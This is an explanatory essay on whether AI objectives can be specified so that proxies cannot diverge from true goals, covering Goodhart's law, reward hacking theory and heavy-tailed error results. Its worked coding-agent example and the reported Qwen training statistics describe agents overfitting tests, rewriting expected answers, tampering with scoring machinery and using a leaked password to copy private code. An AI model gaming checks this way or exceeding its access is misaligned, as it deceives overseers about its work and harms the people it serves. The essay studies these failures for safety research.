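# Can an AI objective be specified so that its target cannot come apart from the conditions of its pursuit?

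## What does it mean for a target to come apart from the conditions of its pursuit?

In artificial intelligence, an objective is a quantity that designers set a system to raise or lower. The designers of a chess program can specify exactly what they want, which is to win. But no formula directly computes most of what people want, such as an accurate summary or a lasting repair. So designers choose something a computer can measure and train the system to increase it. At first, a higher measurement usually means a result closer to what people wanted. After enough training, the measurement often keeps rising but the results do not get any closer. The question is whether anyone can specify an objective so that this divergence cannot happen, or so that it does little damage when it does.

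### The vocabulary

The *true goal* is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is the measurable quantity they use in its place. The *target* is the quantity that training or search pushes up, and it is usually a proxy. *Optimisation* is a search that repeatedly tries options and favours those that score higher on the target. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the search favours them. Picking the best of a million drafts applies far more pressure than picking the better of two.

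Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the *agent*) learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each situation, or with what probability. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The rewards from one whole run add up to the *return*, with later rewards usually counting for less. Chance makes the same policy do better on some runs than on others, so researchers compare policies by their average, the *expected return*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it in the standard way, which written out is

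J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and E means the average over runs. A policy's J depends on the reward function used to compute it. The same policy can therefore have a high J_proxy, computed with the proxy reward, and a low J_true, computed with the reward the designers would have written if they could.

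When developers can't write a formula for good work, they often ask people to rate or compare outputs and train a network, called a *reward model*, to predict the answers. The reward model measures quality only indirectly, because it predicts ratings, which are a stand-in for quality. Skalse and colleagues list a case from 2017 in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object got a high score from the reward model by placing itself between the object and the camera instead.

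### Goodhart and Campbell

An early example comes from central banks, which began using the money supply to guide policy in the early 1970s. Each bank chose the measure of money whose past relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation, looked most stable. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own account reposted on a central-banking blog, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis.

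Goodhart credits the wording of his law that most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It comes from Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper about the auditing of British universities. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, had already given the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern's version is catchier and broader than Goodhart's, which was about a correlation that held while nobody tried to use it for control.

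The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell independently reached a similar conclusion from the evaluation of social programmes. According to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), he did so before Goodhart. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the children the answers to items on the final test. When this came out, the contractors argued, with some support from the wording of the agreement, that the agreed goal was higher scores on that one test.

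Goodhart's sentence describes a statistical relationship breaking down. Campbell's also covers people falsifying the count and harming the work being measured. These are three different failures, and a small software example helps distinguish them.

### One bug and three perfect scores

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong total whenever a customer enters two discount codes. The owner asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to fix the bug. Twenty automated tests then run the edited code on sample baskets and compare the totals with the correct ones. The agent scores 1 if all twenty pass and 0 otherwise.

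Developers train real coding agents in much this way. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the group that builds Alibaba's Qwen models makes such tasks. The team takes a repair already merged into a public project, restores the project to its state before the repair, and rewards the agent if its code passes the tests that belong to the repair. They keep a task only if its tests fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. This check establishes that the tests can tell one bad version from one good version, but it establishes very little about how they would judge the many other versions an agent might write.

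A perfect score means success only in certain circumstances, the *pursuit conditions*, which come in three kinds.

*Validity conditions* are the range of situations in which the proxy tracks the true goal. In the shop, the tests have to represent what real customers do. Suppose all twenty sample baskets use percentage discounts, and the agent writes a repair that handles those but gets fixed-sum vouchers wrong. It scores 1 without cheating, but customers with vouchers still pay the wrong total. An agent can also break validity more crudely, by writing code that recognises the twenty baskets and returns the expected totals. This is a typical hack as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) defines it, which is code written to pass the tests without solving the problem for inputs in general. Some test files in that work require two different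 outputs for the same input. No legitimate program can pass those files, so a perfect score on them shows that the code is a hack.

One standard check is to hold some tests back. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of behaviour, gives the agent a folder containing the problem, a solution file, a testing script and most of the test cases. A random 30 per cent of the cases, up to ten, stay out of the folder, and the agent does not know they exist. Code that merely recognises the visible cases will fail on the hidden ones. The check would not help with the shop's vouchers, though, because hidden tests from the same stock would also cover only percentage discounts.

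*Measurement conditions* require that the process producing the score is intact and free of the agent's influence. The agent violates them if it leaves the checkout code broken and changes the expected totals in the test file to match what the code already returns. It then scores 1 without repairing anything. Raising the score by changing the process that produces it is called *reward tampering*. *EvilGenie* deliberately allows this by letting the agent edit every file in the folder, including the testing script.

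*Conduct conditions* are requirements on how the agent pursues the goal, such as honesty or staying within authorised access. This time the agent repairs the bug properly, for both percentages and vouchers, and leaves the tests alone. But it copied the repair from another company's private code, which it opened with an administrator's password that someone had left in a settings file. It scores 1 again. Every customer pays the right total, but the owner now has to account for a break-in. Improving the twenty tests would not catch this, because they examine only the finished code. The Qwen Team make the same point about their own rewards, which measure whether a repair passes but not how the agent produced it.

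All three kinds of behaviour occur in ordinary training. The Qwen Team ran an automated review of the attempts of its model Qwen-Turbo, which passed the tests in 59.99 per cent of cases overall. The team groups the suspicious behaviours by where the opportunity came from. The table instead groups most of them by the pursuit condition each one puts in doubt.

| Behaviour | Condition in doubt | Share of attempts | Pass rate in those attempts |
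|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the visible tests | Validity | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected answers | Measurement | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the scoring machinery | Measurement | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Searching the project's history | Conduct | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Looking up an outside fix | Conduct | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | Conduct | 4.32% | 72.34% |

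These shares measure how often agents behaved in ways that could let them pass without doing the work, not how often cheating succeeded. Tampering was associated with fewer passes, perhaps because the team had already removed some shortcuts from the environment and tampering no longer worked. It is just as possible that the model tampered mostly on tasks where it was stuck. Retrieving the solution was weakly correlated with passing (0.054, where 1 is perfect). Even a weak correlation matters in training, because training reinforces whatever passed.

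The three kinds can overlap. If an agent edits a test file after the owner has told it not to, it breaks both a measurement condition and a conduct condition. Skalse and colleagues call the line between tampering with a reward and gaming it "somewhat imprecise", because a designer could in principle write a reward function that penalises tampering, provided the effects of the tampering show up in the function's inputs. The division is still useful because the remedies differ. Designers can write better tests where the tests are thin, restrict access to an exposed scorer, and have someone watch the work as it happens to catch break-ins.

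### Decoupling

All these cases involve *decoupling*, in which the target rises while a pursuit condition fails, so the true goal stalls or falls. The break-in fits this definition only if the owner wanted other people's systems respected, which she surely did, even if she never wrote it down.

Decoupling is closely related to the "Goodhart effect", which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They trace it to four mechanisms: noise, extreme values, causal interference and other agents with goals of their own. Their definition applies only if the proxy was useful to begin with, and the same is true of decoupling. If the owner had paid her agent by the line of code and received ten thousand useless lines, she would have chosen a bad score from the start,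 so there would have been no decoupling. Similarly, according to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the term "reward hacking" arguably does not apply when optimising a reward lowers the true reward but the reward was never a good proxy.

A proxy can separate from the true reward late in training. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern from experiments published in 2018 and 2022, in which the two rise together at first, then the true reward collapses, sometimes suddenly, while the proxy keeps rising. The same might happen in the shop. While the agent fails most of its tasks, learning to repair bugs is probably the easiest way to pass more of them. Once it passes nearly all the tasks it can do honestly, the remaining reward is in tasks it can't. A long record of agreement between score and goal is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if it comes from a time when the agent was less capable.

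"Inseparable from the conditions of pursuit" is not an established term. Machine-learning researchers study the problem as reward hacking or specification gaming, as reward tampering when it involves the scorer, and more recently as verification. Economists and public policy researchers discuss it under Goodhart's law and perverse incentives. Moral philosophers ask a related question about whether honesty, for example, limits the pursuit of a goal or is part of what achieving the goal means.

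### How strong a tie?

Requiring a target to be inseparable from the conditions of its pursuit can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about whether this is achievable sometimes mean different things by it.

The strongest reading is that *separation is impossible*. No change to the agent's policy could raise the target through a broken condition while the true goal stays flat or falls. For the shop, this would require tests that no wrong program passes, a scorer that nothing can alter, and a score that drops to 0 after any trespass. The closest formal notion is an *unhackable* proxy, which no change of policy can raise while lowering the true reward, and it is very demanding. The Qwen Team doubt that a fixed score could meet this standard in practice, concluding that no fixed reward function stays effective as the agent's ability grows. Their conclusion rests on one group's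 experience with coding agents and a general argument, and it does not rule out the weaker readings.

A weaker requirement is that *separation never benefits the optimiser*. The agent can still edit the test file, but doing so doesn't raise its score. The owner might keep a clean copy of the tests elsewhere and set the score to 0 whenever a log shows an edit. Making an honest, complete repair the highest-scoring option is not enough, because the agent may be unable to complete the repair. Its alternative to tampering is then honest failure, which also scores 0, so any tampering that the log misses scores higher. Skalse and colleagues compare every pair of policies in their definition, instead of looking only at the best one, for a related reason. Reinforcement learning often settles on policies well short of the best, and nobody can predict which.

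The weakest demand is that *separation does bounded harm*. Conditions may fail, and the agent may even profit, but the true goal never drops below a floor:

J_true(π) ≥ J_true(π₀) − ε

Here π₀ is a *reference policy*, a baseline behaviour the designers already trust, and ε is the loss they will accept. The owner can get something like this without improving her tests. She can give the agent a copy of the code without passwords or customer records, cut the agent's connection to the outside, and have a programmer read the repair before it goes live. If the programmer spots a bad repair, the owner loses only an afternoon.

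Someone still has to set the floor. *Correlated Proxies* requires any good definition of reward hacking to name a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred, but it finds little earlier work on where to put one. A repair that handles percentages and botches vouchers is better than the old checkout but worse than what a competent programmer would have delivered, so whether it counts as hacking depends on which of the two sets the threshold. Nobody can fully measure J_true, so the owner cannot confirm the bound by watching the score. She has to get it from limits on what the agent can do or on how far its behaviour may stray from the baseline.

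## How do proxies diverge from what they stand for?

An option, meaning anything a search can choose, such as a draft, a plan or a policy, can score well on a proxy because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. Let G be the option's worth by the true goal, M its proxy score, and ξ (xi) the error, so that M = G + ξ. A search that uses only M can't distinguish a high G from a high ξ. Manheim and Garrabrant name four mechanisms by which overrated options can get the highest scores: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

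### Selecting for luck

In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. Suppose the score is the sum of the true value G and an error ξ, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1). About one option in 430 then scores above 4.

Take an option that scores exactly 4. It might be worth 4 with no error, or worth 0 with an error of 4, or anything in between. The probability density of a pair is proportional to exp(−(G² + ξ²)/2), which makes a worth of 2 with an error of 2 about 55 times as likely as a worth of 0 with an error of 4. The even split is the likeliest, and because the two curves are identical it is also the average:

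E[G | M = m] = m/2

So an option scoring 4 has an expected worth of 2, and one scoring 6 has an expected worth of 3. Both expected worths are lower than the scores but far above that of the average option, and choosing the highest score is still right. Manheim gives the example of basketball, where height correlates with skill, but the best few players among very tall people are unlikely to be the very tallest.

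This case strains the validity condition, but validity doesn't fail at any particular point. The proxy is imprecise but tracks the goal on average at every score. The true goal neither stalls nor falls in this example, so this isn't decoupling. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* similarly questions whether Goodhart's original law covers the regressional case. The regularities Goodhart described collapsed, whereas this one holds at every score.

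### When large errors are common

The result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes large errors extremely rare. A *heavy-tailed* distribution makes extreme values much more common. Suppose the goal is distributed as before, but the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. An option can now score above 10 mainly by being worth 9 or more, which happens less than once in a billion billion options, or by having an error of around 10, which happens about once in a thousand. Nearly every option scoring above 10 is therefore of ordinary value with a very large error.

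Mild selection for high scores raises expected worth, but stronger selection removes nearly all of the gain. Expected worth is about 1.3 among options scoring above 3, about 0.3 among those above 10, and about 0.03 among those above 100, which is hardly better than choosing at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out how the outcome depends on the shapes of the two distributions. They keep only a top fraction of options by proxy score, shrink that fraction towards zero, and track the expected goal and its correlation with the score among the options that remain.

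- If goal and error are both normal, the correlation fades to zero, but extremely slowly.
- If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential (large errors are rare, but less rare than under a bell curve), the expected goal rises and then levels off. With an average error of 0.1 it stops at about 0.9. Past that point, asking for a higher score only adds error.
- If the goal is spread evenly and the error follows a power law, as in the 1/x³ example, the expected goal rises and then falls back to 0.5, the value with no selection.
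- If both follow power laws, the heavier tail wins. When the goal's tail is heavier, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the top. When the error's tail is much heavier, the correlation among top scorers turns negative.

They also computed results numerically for a log-normal error, another skewed distribution. The expected goal rose, fell and then rose again to a new high. They have not proved this and warn that the computation may be unreliable.

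In all of these cases, selection can waste effort, but in expectation it can't do worse on the goal than a random pick. As long as the error is independent of the goal, a better option needs less luck to clear any given threshold, so it is at least as likely to clear it as a worse one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "weak" when the correlation between score and goal among top scorers reaches zero and "strong" when it turns negative. This correlation shows how well the score ranks the top scorers, which is only part of what designers care about. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore define the outcomes mainly by the limit of the expected goal, E[G | M > m], as the required score m rises towards its maximum.

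| Outcome | Correlation of score and goal among high scorers | Expected goal in the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Reaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Reaches its maximum | Normal goal, normal error |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Goal between 0 and 1, independent exponential or power-law error |
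| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum | Error that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest |

For a normal distribution the maximum is infinity, so "reaches" there means growing without limit. In the benign case, the goal keeps improving while the correlation vanishes. The correlation vanishes because nearly all options that clear a very high threshold clear it narrowly. Their scores bunch together while their true worth still varies, so the score no longer predicts which are better, even though they are all good. The power-law case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong is only weak by the newer definition, because the goal falls back to 0.5 rather than 0.

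### Errors that depend on the goal

It is convenient, but often wrong, to assume that a proxy's error is independent of the quality it measures. A reviewer may find a subtly wrong proof harder to mark accurately than a correct one, so the size of the error depends on the quality of the proof. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption.

With normal distributions this changes little. If the goal has variance a (the square of its standard deviation), the error has variance b, and the two have covariance c, a measure of how far they move together, then for large m

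E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 again gives one half. The result requires the goal to vary more than the error, which guarantees that a + c, the covariance between the goal and the proxy, is positive. This rules out proxies that were negatively correlated with the goal from the start. The outcome stays benign whatever the value of c.

With heavy-tailed errors, the divergence can become strong. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal is never negative, and options worth little tend to have large errors. Averaged over all options, the error x follows a power law with density proportional to 1/x^b. As the required score m rises, the expected goal shrinks toward zero, its worst possible value, in proportion to 1/m^(b−1). If b is 4, doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to an eighth. A larger b means a lighter tail, but it makes the goal fall faster.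 Lighter-tailed errors are usually safer when the error is independent of the goal, but this can reverse when the error depends on the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more disturbing case, in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail for worse options. Selecting on the proxy then drives the expected value of the goal to minus infinity. Designers could carefully confirm that the proxy was unbiased and equally precise for good and bad options and still miss the problem, which lies entirely in very rare errors that an ordinary validation sample would probably not include.

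El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate something closer to a deployed system. A recommender shows a user a series of items, each represented by a number, and the user says whether the next one should be higher or lower. The user's requests drift towards what they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the recommender, the proxy and the true goal have a correlation of 0.8, high enough that most people would call the proxy good. Yet the version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scores only 986 on the true goal, while the best available version scores 56,539. They don't regard the example as compelling evidence about practice, but it shows how a test on fixed data can miss a failure that arises only when a system changes its users.

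All these results model optimisation as discarding options below a threshold. Training a neural network works differently, because each step starts from the result of the last one and there is no fixed pool of options. The theorems describe what selection does to a given population, so applying them to training requires a further argument that the population resembles what training would produce.

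### Leaving the range where the proxy worked

*Extremal* Goodhart can occur without randomness. Selecting for the proxy leads to situations unlike those in which anyone observed it working. The proxy fails there because a condition for its validity no longer holds, and it relates differently to its target.

A proxy can diverge from its target because it is too simple, which Manheim and Garrabrant call *model insufficiency*. Suppose a gardener has records of plants that received up to 5 litres of water a week, and the true yield from x litres is x − x²/50. The curve bends only slightly in that range, so a straight line, "yield equals litres", looks close enough. At 5 litres it predicts a yield of 5, and the true yield is 4.5. A machine told to maximise the predicted yield keeps adding water, but the true yield peaks at 25 litres and falls back to zero at 50, where the line predicts 50.

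Alternatively, the world itself may follow a different rule past some point, which they call a *change in regime*. Their example is wind, whose relationship with height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. Someone who had learned the lower relationship perfectly could still be wrong higher up. Instruments have regimes too. For example, a gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit. More data from the familiar range would help the gardener a little by revealing the bend, but it would not help with a change in regime.

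### Acting on the measure

*Causal* Goodhart arises when the optimiser intervenes, rather than only choosing among options, and the intervention changes the relationship that made the proxy useful. For example, a map of wind speeds is reliable for choosing a site for one windmill, but covering the area with windmills changes the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen without any uncertainty or mistake about how wind works.

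They distinguish interventions by where they fall in the causal chain. A teacher might train pupils in general test-taking skill, which affects their scores on two different tests. Both scores go up, but the correlation between them probably goes down, because test-taking skill, a common cause of both, now varies less between pupils. An intervention might also act on a link between the goal and the metric, changing the metric but not the goal. In either case a validity condition fails. The teacher could also change the grades directly. This is *metric manipulation*, and it breaks a measurement condition, as the coding agent does when it rewrites the expected totals in the online shop's test file.

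*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras. However accurately the authorities counted the bodies, more dead cobras no longer meant fewer live ones, because the payment gave people a reason to change something that had been constant when the authorities chose the measure. In a milder version that Manheim describes, a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking questions. The pupils then ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning.

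An agent can also exploit a measure without any reward from the person using it. Suppose a recruiter scores applicants on ability plus polish, and an agency coaches its most profitable clients in polish. The recruiter's selection then favours those clients, even though ability and profitability are unrelated. Manheim and Garrabrant model Campbell's law with a formula that has this structure.

An adversary may break any of the three pursuit conditions. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* reasonably argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. This category is defined by who causes the failure, while the other three are defined by how the failure happens, and most adversaries work through one of those three.

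Proxy failure is common in human affairs. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* claims that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to biology, including addiction and animal signalling, and treats proxy failure as an inherent risk in any goal-oriented system. Whether the ecological examples are failures is contested.

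### Search finds the overrated options

The probability results take a population of options and raise the cutoff for selection. More often, a designer has a search procedure and wants to know what happens when it considers more options. Decision analysts encountered this problem long before machine-learning researchers did. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) introduced the name for it.

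*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) goes through their examples. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and an analyst estimates each with an independent normal error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who always picks the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten, and it would be about 4.9 with a million.

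The general proof compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, and its true value is no higher. Its error (the estimate minus the true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero. So the chosen option's average error, or disappointment, can't be negative.

The effect is smaller when the options differ in true value, though the reduction is less than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a mistake in their simulation. When three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first printed, and the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. The effect is also smaller when the estimates share errors, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't affect which option is chosen.

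Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about how good options usually are. In the example where the goal and error are both standard normal, this halves every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the choice unchanged because the ranking stays the same. The remedy changes the choice when some estimates are noisier than others, which is where the curse does most damage. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, gives an example. Five actions are each worth $10, and an agent can estimate them to within about $2. Another five each lose $20, and the agent's estimates of those are off by about $100. The agent will pick a losing action roughly nine times in ten, because one of the noisier estimates is almost bound to come out high.

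The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of this effect with Goodhart's law. Suppose designers try to convey their values V to a powerful AI and give it a utility function U, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. Even if U is right on average, maximising it implicitly selects for outcomes where U exceeds V, because these are over-represented among the outcomes with very high U. This can happen without any intent to cheat or any knowledge of V. A more powerful system searches more widely, so it finds smaller flaws in U.

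The curse can also undermine the obvious fixes. A sceptical prior helps only if it is right, and a wide search may find the cases where it is wrong. Designers could instead tell the AI to treat U as its current estimate of some deeper target and to be cautious where the estimate is uncertain, but they must still define that target. Arbital gives the example of a definition that refers to human brains in a particular way. While the AI knows little about brains, it stays cautious and listens when people object. Once it has studied brains thoroughly, it becomes certain what the definition implies and stops treating objections as evidence. If the definition was wrong, the AI loses its caution just when it has become more capable.

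It is less clear whether the curse must always occur. Arbital says that nobody had convincingly written out the conditions for it, and gives the bivariate normal case as a counterexample, since choosing the option with the highest proxy score there still yields a very high value on the goal. It suggests that the curse comes from an asymmetry, in that achieving the goal raises the proxy but leaves it far below its maximum. An AI that maximised real happiness would produce more smiles than usual, but only a minuscule fraction of the number possible. An AI that maximised smiles as a proxy for happiness could instead fill the world with microscopic smiling faces, which contain no happiness.

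Theorems on heavy tails give some of the conditions under which a proxy diverges from its goal. If the proxy's errors have light tails and are independent of the goal, searching more options at worst wastes effort. If the errors have a 1/x³ tail, the largest among a million options is around 100, compared with roughly 5 for normal errors, and is much larger than any plausible difference in the options' true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed error can also make a penalty for straying from a reference policy ineffective.

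### What a better measure can repair

A more precise measure shrinks the regressional gap. If the shop owner from the earlier example could average four independent measures of a repair, each with an error variance of 1, the average would have an error variance of a quarter. An option scoring 4 would then have an expected worth of 3.2 instead of 2. Manheim likewise recommends combining several imperfect measures. The gain depends on their errors being independent, and four test suites written by the same person probably miss many of the same faults. Some gap remains as long as the measure is inexact, but in the normal case it does the designers little harm.

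Heavy-tailed errors are much harder to fix by making the scores more precise. Averaging a few scores leaves a power-law tail with the same exponent. Taking the median of three independent scores works better, because the median is badly wrong only if at least two of the scores are. If each score has a one in a thousand chance of an error above 10, the median's chance is about three in a million. But the median's errors still have a power-law tail, so a sufficiently strong search will find large ones.

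El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how closely a proxy must correlate with its goal for selection to be safe. When the goal is bounded and the proxy's error follows a power law, selecting less than about the top 49 per cent of options can be counterproductive even if the correlation is 0.9. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend on how the goal is distributed. In one of their examples where the goal also followed a power law, the harm appeared only when selecting about the top one in four million.

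Better models and data from unusual situations can remove particular extremal failures. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* classes both regressional and extremal failures as over-optimisation mistakes that people should be able to avoid. That is plausible if the designers are willing to stop optimising early. If they want to continue, they have to trust the proxy across a growing range of situations, including some that nobody has yet produced.

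Causal failures are the easiest to fix by designing a better measure, since no one could manipulate a measure that only real success can raise. Manheim gives an example from nutrition research, where scientists can measure food intake or nutrients in the body directly instead of relying on people's own reports of what they eat. Removing steps between the goal and the measure leaves fewer places to interfere.

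To counter adversaries who game a metric, Manheim suggests keeping it secret, randomising it or choosing it after the fact, but notes that these measures reduce fairness and transparency. They make gaming harder without removing the motive for it. They may also work less well on an AI in training than on job applicants, because the AI can make millions of attempts and learn a little about the hidden rule from each reward.

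## Can an imperfect proxy ever be safe to optimise without limit?

Improving a proxy makes it fail later or less badly. Designers might hope to go further and find a proxy whose omissions are harmless, which they could optimise as hard as they liked without losing any of the true goal. People give each other incomplete instructions all the time, and usually nothing goes wrong. The mathematical results for reward-maximising agents are mostly discouraging, but each rests on assumptions that designers can sometimes avoid.

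### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* on a given set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy and the true reward are unhackable if no switch of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A *trivial* proxy, which gives every policy the same score, and an *equivalent* one, which ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, always meet this condition but are of little interest.

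Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, which gives eight policies. The owner values each clean room at 1, so the true rewards are (1, 1, 1).

Suppose she rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, so the proxy is (1, 1, 0). This proxy is safe because a higher score means at least one more rewarded room is clean, and the most the robot can give up in exchange is the kitchen, which is worth no more. Now suppose she rewards only the attic, (1, 0, 0). This proxy is hackable because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although she would rather have the two rooms clean.

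Wrong weights can also be harmless or harmful. Equal rewards are a safe proxy for true values of (1, 1.5, 2), because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, equal rewards are unsafe, because the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together. The owner needs a fair idea of what each room is worth to her to tell whether equal rewards are safe.

Even the proxy (1, 1, 0) is safe only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it, and can't clean it with some probability in between. With probabilities allowed, cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores higher on the proxy than cleaning only the kitchen every time (0.5 against 0), but is worth less (0.5 against 1).

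### Why small changes are enough

Skalse and colleagues' first theorem generalises this failure to any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies contains an open subset, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy whose action probabilities a designer could change slightly, in any combination, without leaving the set. The set of all policies that assign probabilities to actions meets this condition. The paper's abstract gives a shorter version, that two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, but this omits the case where the rewards are equivalent.

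The proof uses *visit counts*. For each state s and action a, a policy's visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. The expected return is then a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. All policies with the same return lie on a plane whose tilt depends only on the reward. An open set of policies fills a small solid region in this space.

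Two planes pass through any point inside that region, one of equal true reward and one of equal proxy reward. If the planes cross, they divide the space around the point into four wedges. In one wedge, the proxy reward is higher than at the point and the true reward is lower. However thin this wedge is, part of it lies inside the region, so it contains an available policy and the rewards are hackable. The rewards can be unhackable only if the planes coincide and both rewards increase towards the same side. Because return is linear in the visit counts, two rewards that rank policies the same way in this small region also rank every other pair of policies the same way.

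The same thing happens in three dimensions with the cleaning robot. It cleans the attic, bedroom and kitchen with probabilities a, b and k. The true reward is a + b + k and the safe-looking proxy is a + b. If all three probabilities start at 0.5, raising a by 0.01 and lowering k by 0.02 increases the proxy by 0.01 but reduces the true reward by 0.01. The eight all-or-nothing policies, which are the corners of a cube, don't allow a trade this small because each probability must be 0 or 1.

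So a designer who wants an unhackable proxy for a probabilistic agent has to, in effect, write down the true reward, except for changes that preserve the ranking of policies, such as doubling every number. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets contain open subsets.

Even a perfect reward would not be enough if the agent plans with an imperfect model of its environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation, by analogy with hacking, as a case where one policy looks better than another in the agent's model but worse in reality. Return isn't linear in the model's probabilities, so the argument with flat planes no longer works. The paper instead compares the directions in which small changes to a policy raise its value in the model and in reality. It concludes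 that exploitation is essentially unavoidable on large policy sets, and it recovers the theorem about rewards as a special case.

### Fewer policies, or a weaker standard

An imperfect proxy can be safe if the agent has only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues' second theorem shows that every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Any two policies that the true reward ranks differently must tie before their order reverses, so stopping at the first tie gives a reward that has lost a distinction without reversing any.

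*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which also requires that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. With just two policies, for instance, the only possibilities are that a proxy ranks them correctly and is equivalent, ranks them wrongly and is hackable, or makes them tie and is trivial. The same paper shows that, for imperfect world models, these conditions don't guarantee an unexploitable pair even on a finite set of policies.

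The finite case has limited practical use. The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but constructing it requires the true reward, which the designers don't have, and that proxy may be only slightly simpler than the true reward. Language models also generate words with probabilities that training adjusts by small amounts, so they are much more like the robot that cleans with some probability than the one with eight options.

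Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable if any possible behaviour has a low proxy score and a high true reward, even if training would never find that behaviour. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. This behaviour would score poorly on dishwashing, so its possibility makes a dishwashing reward hackable. They suggest ignoring cases where the true reward falls only slightly as the proxy score rises, or weighting each case by how likely training is to encounter it. They also stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked.

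*Correlated Proxies* proposes a more lenient test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The test applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy:

J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_ref)

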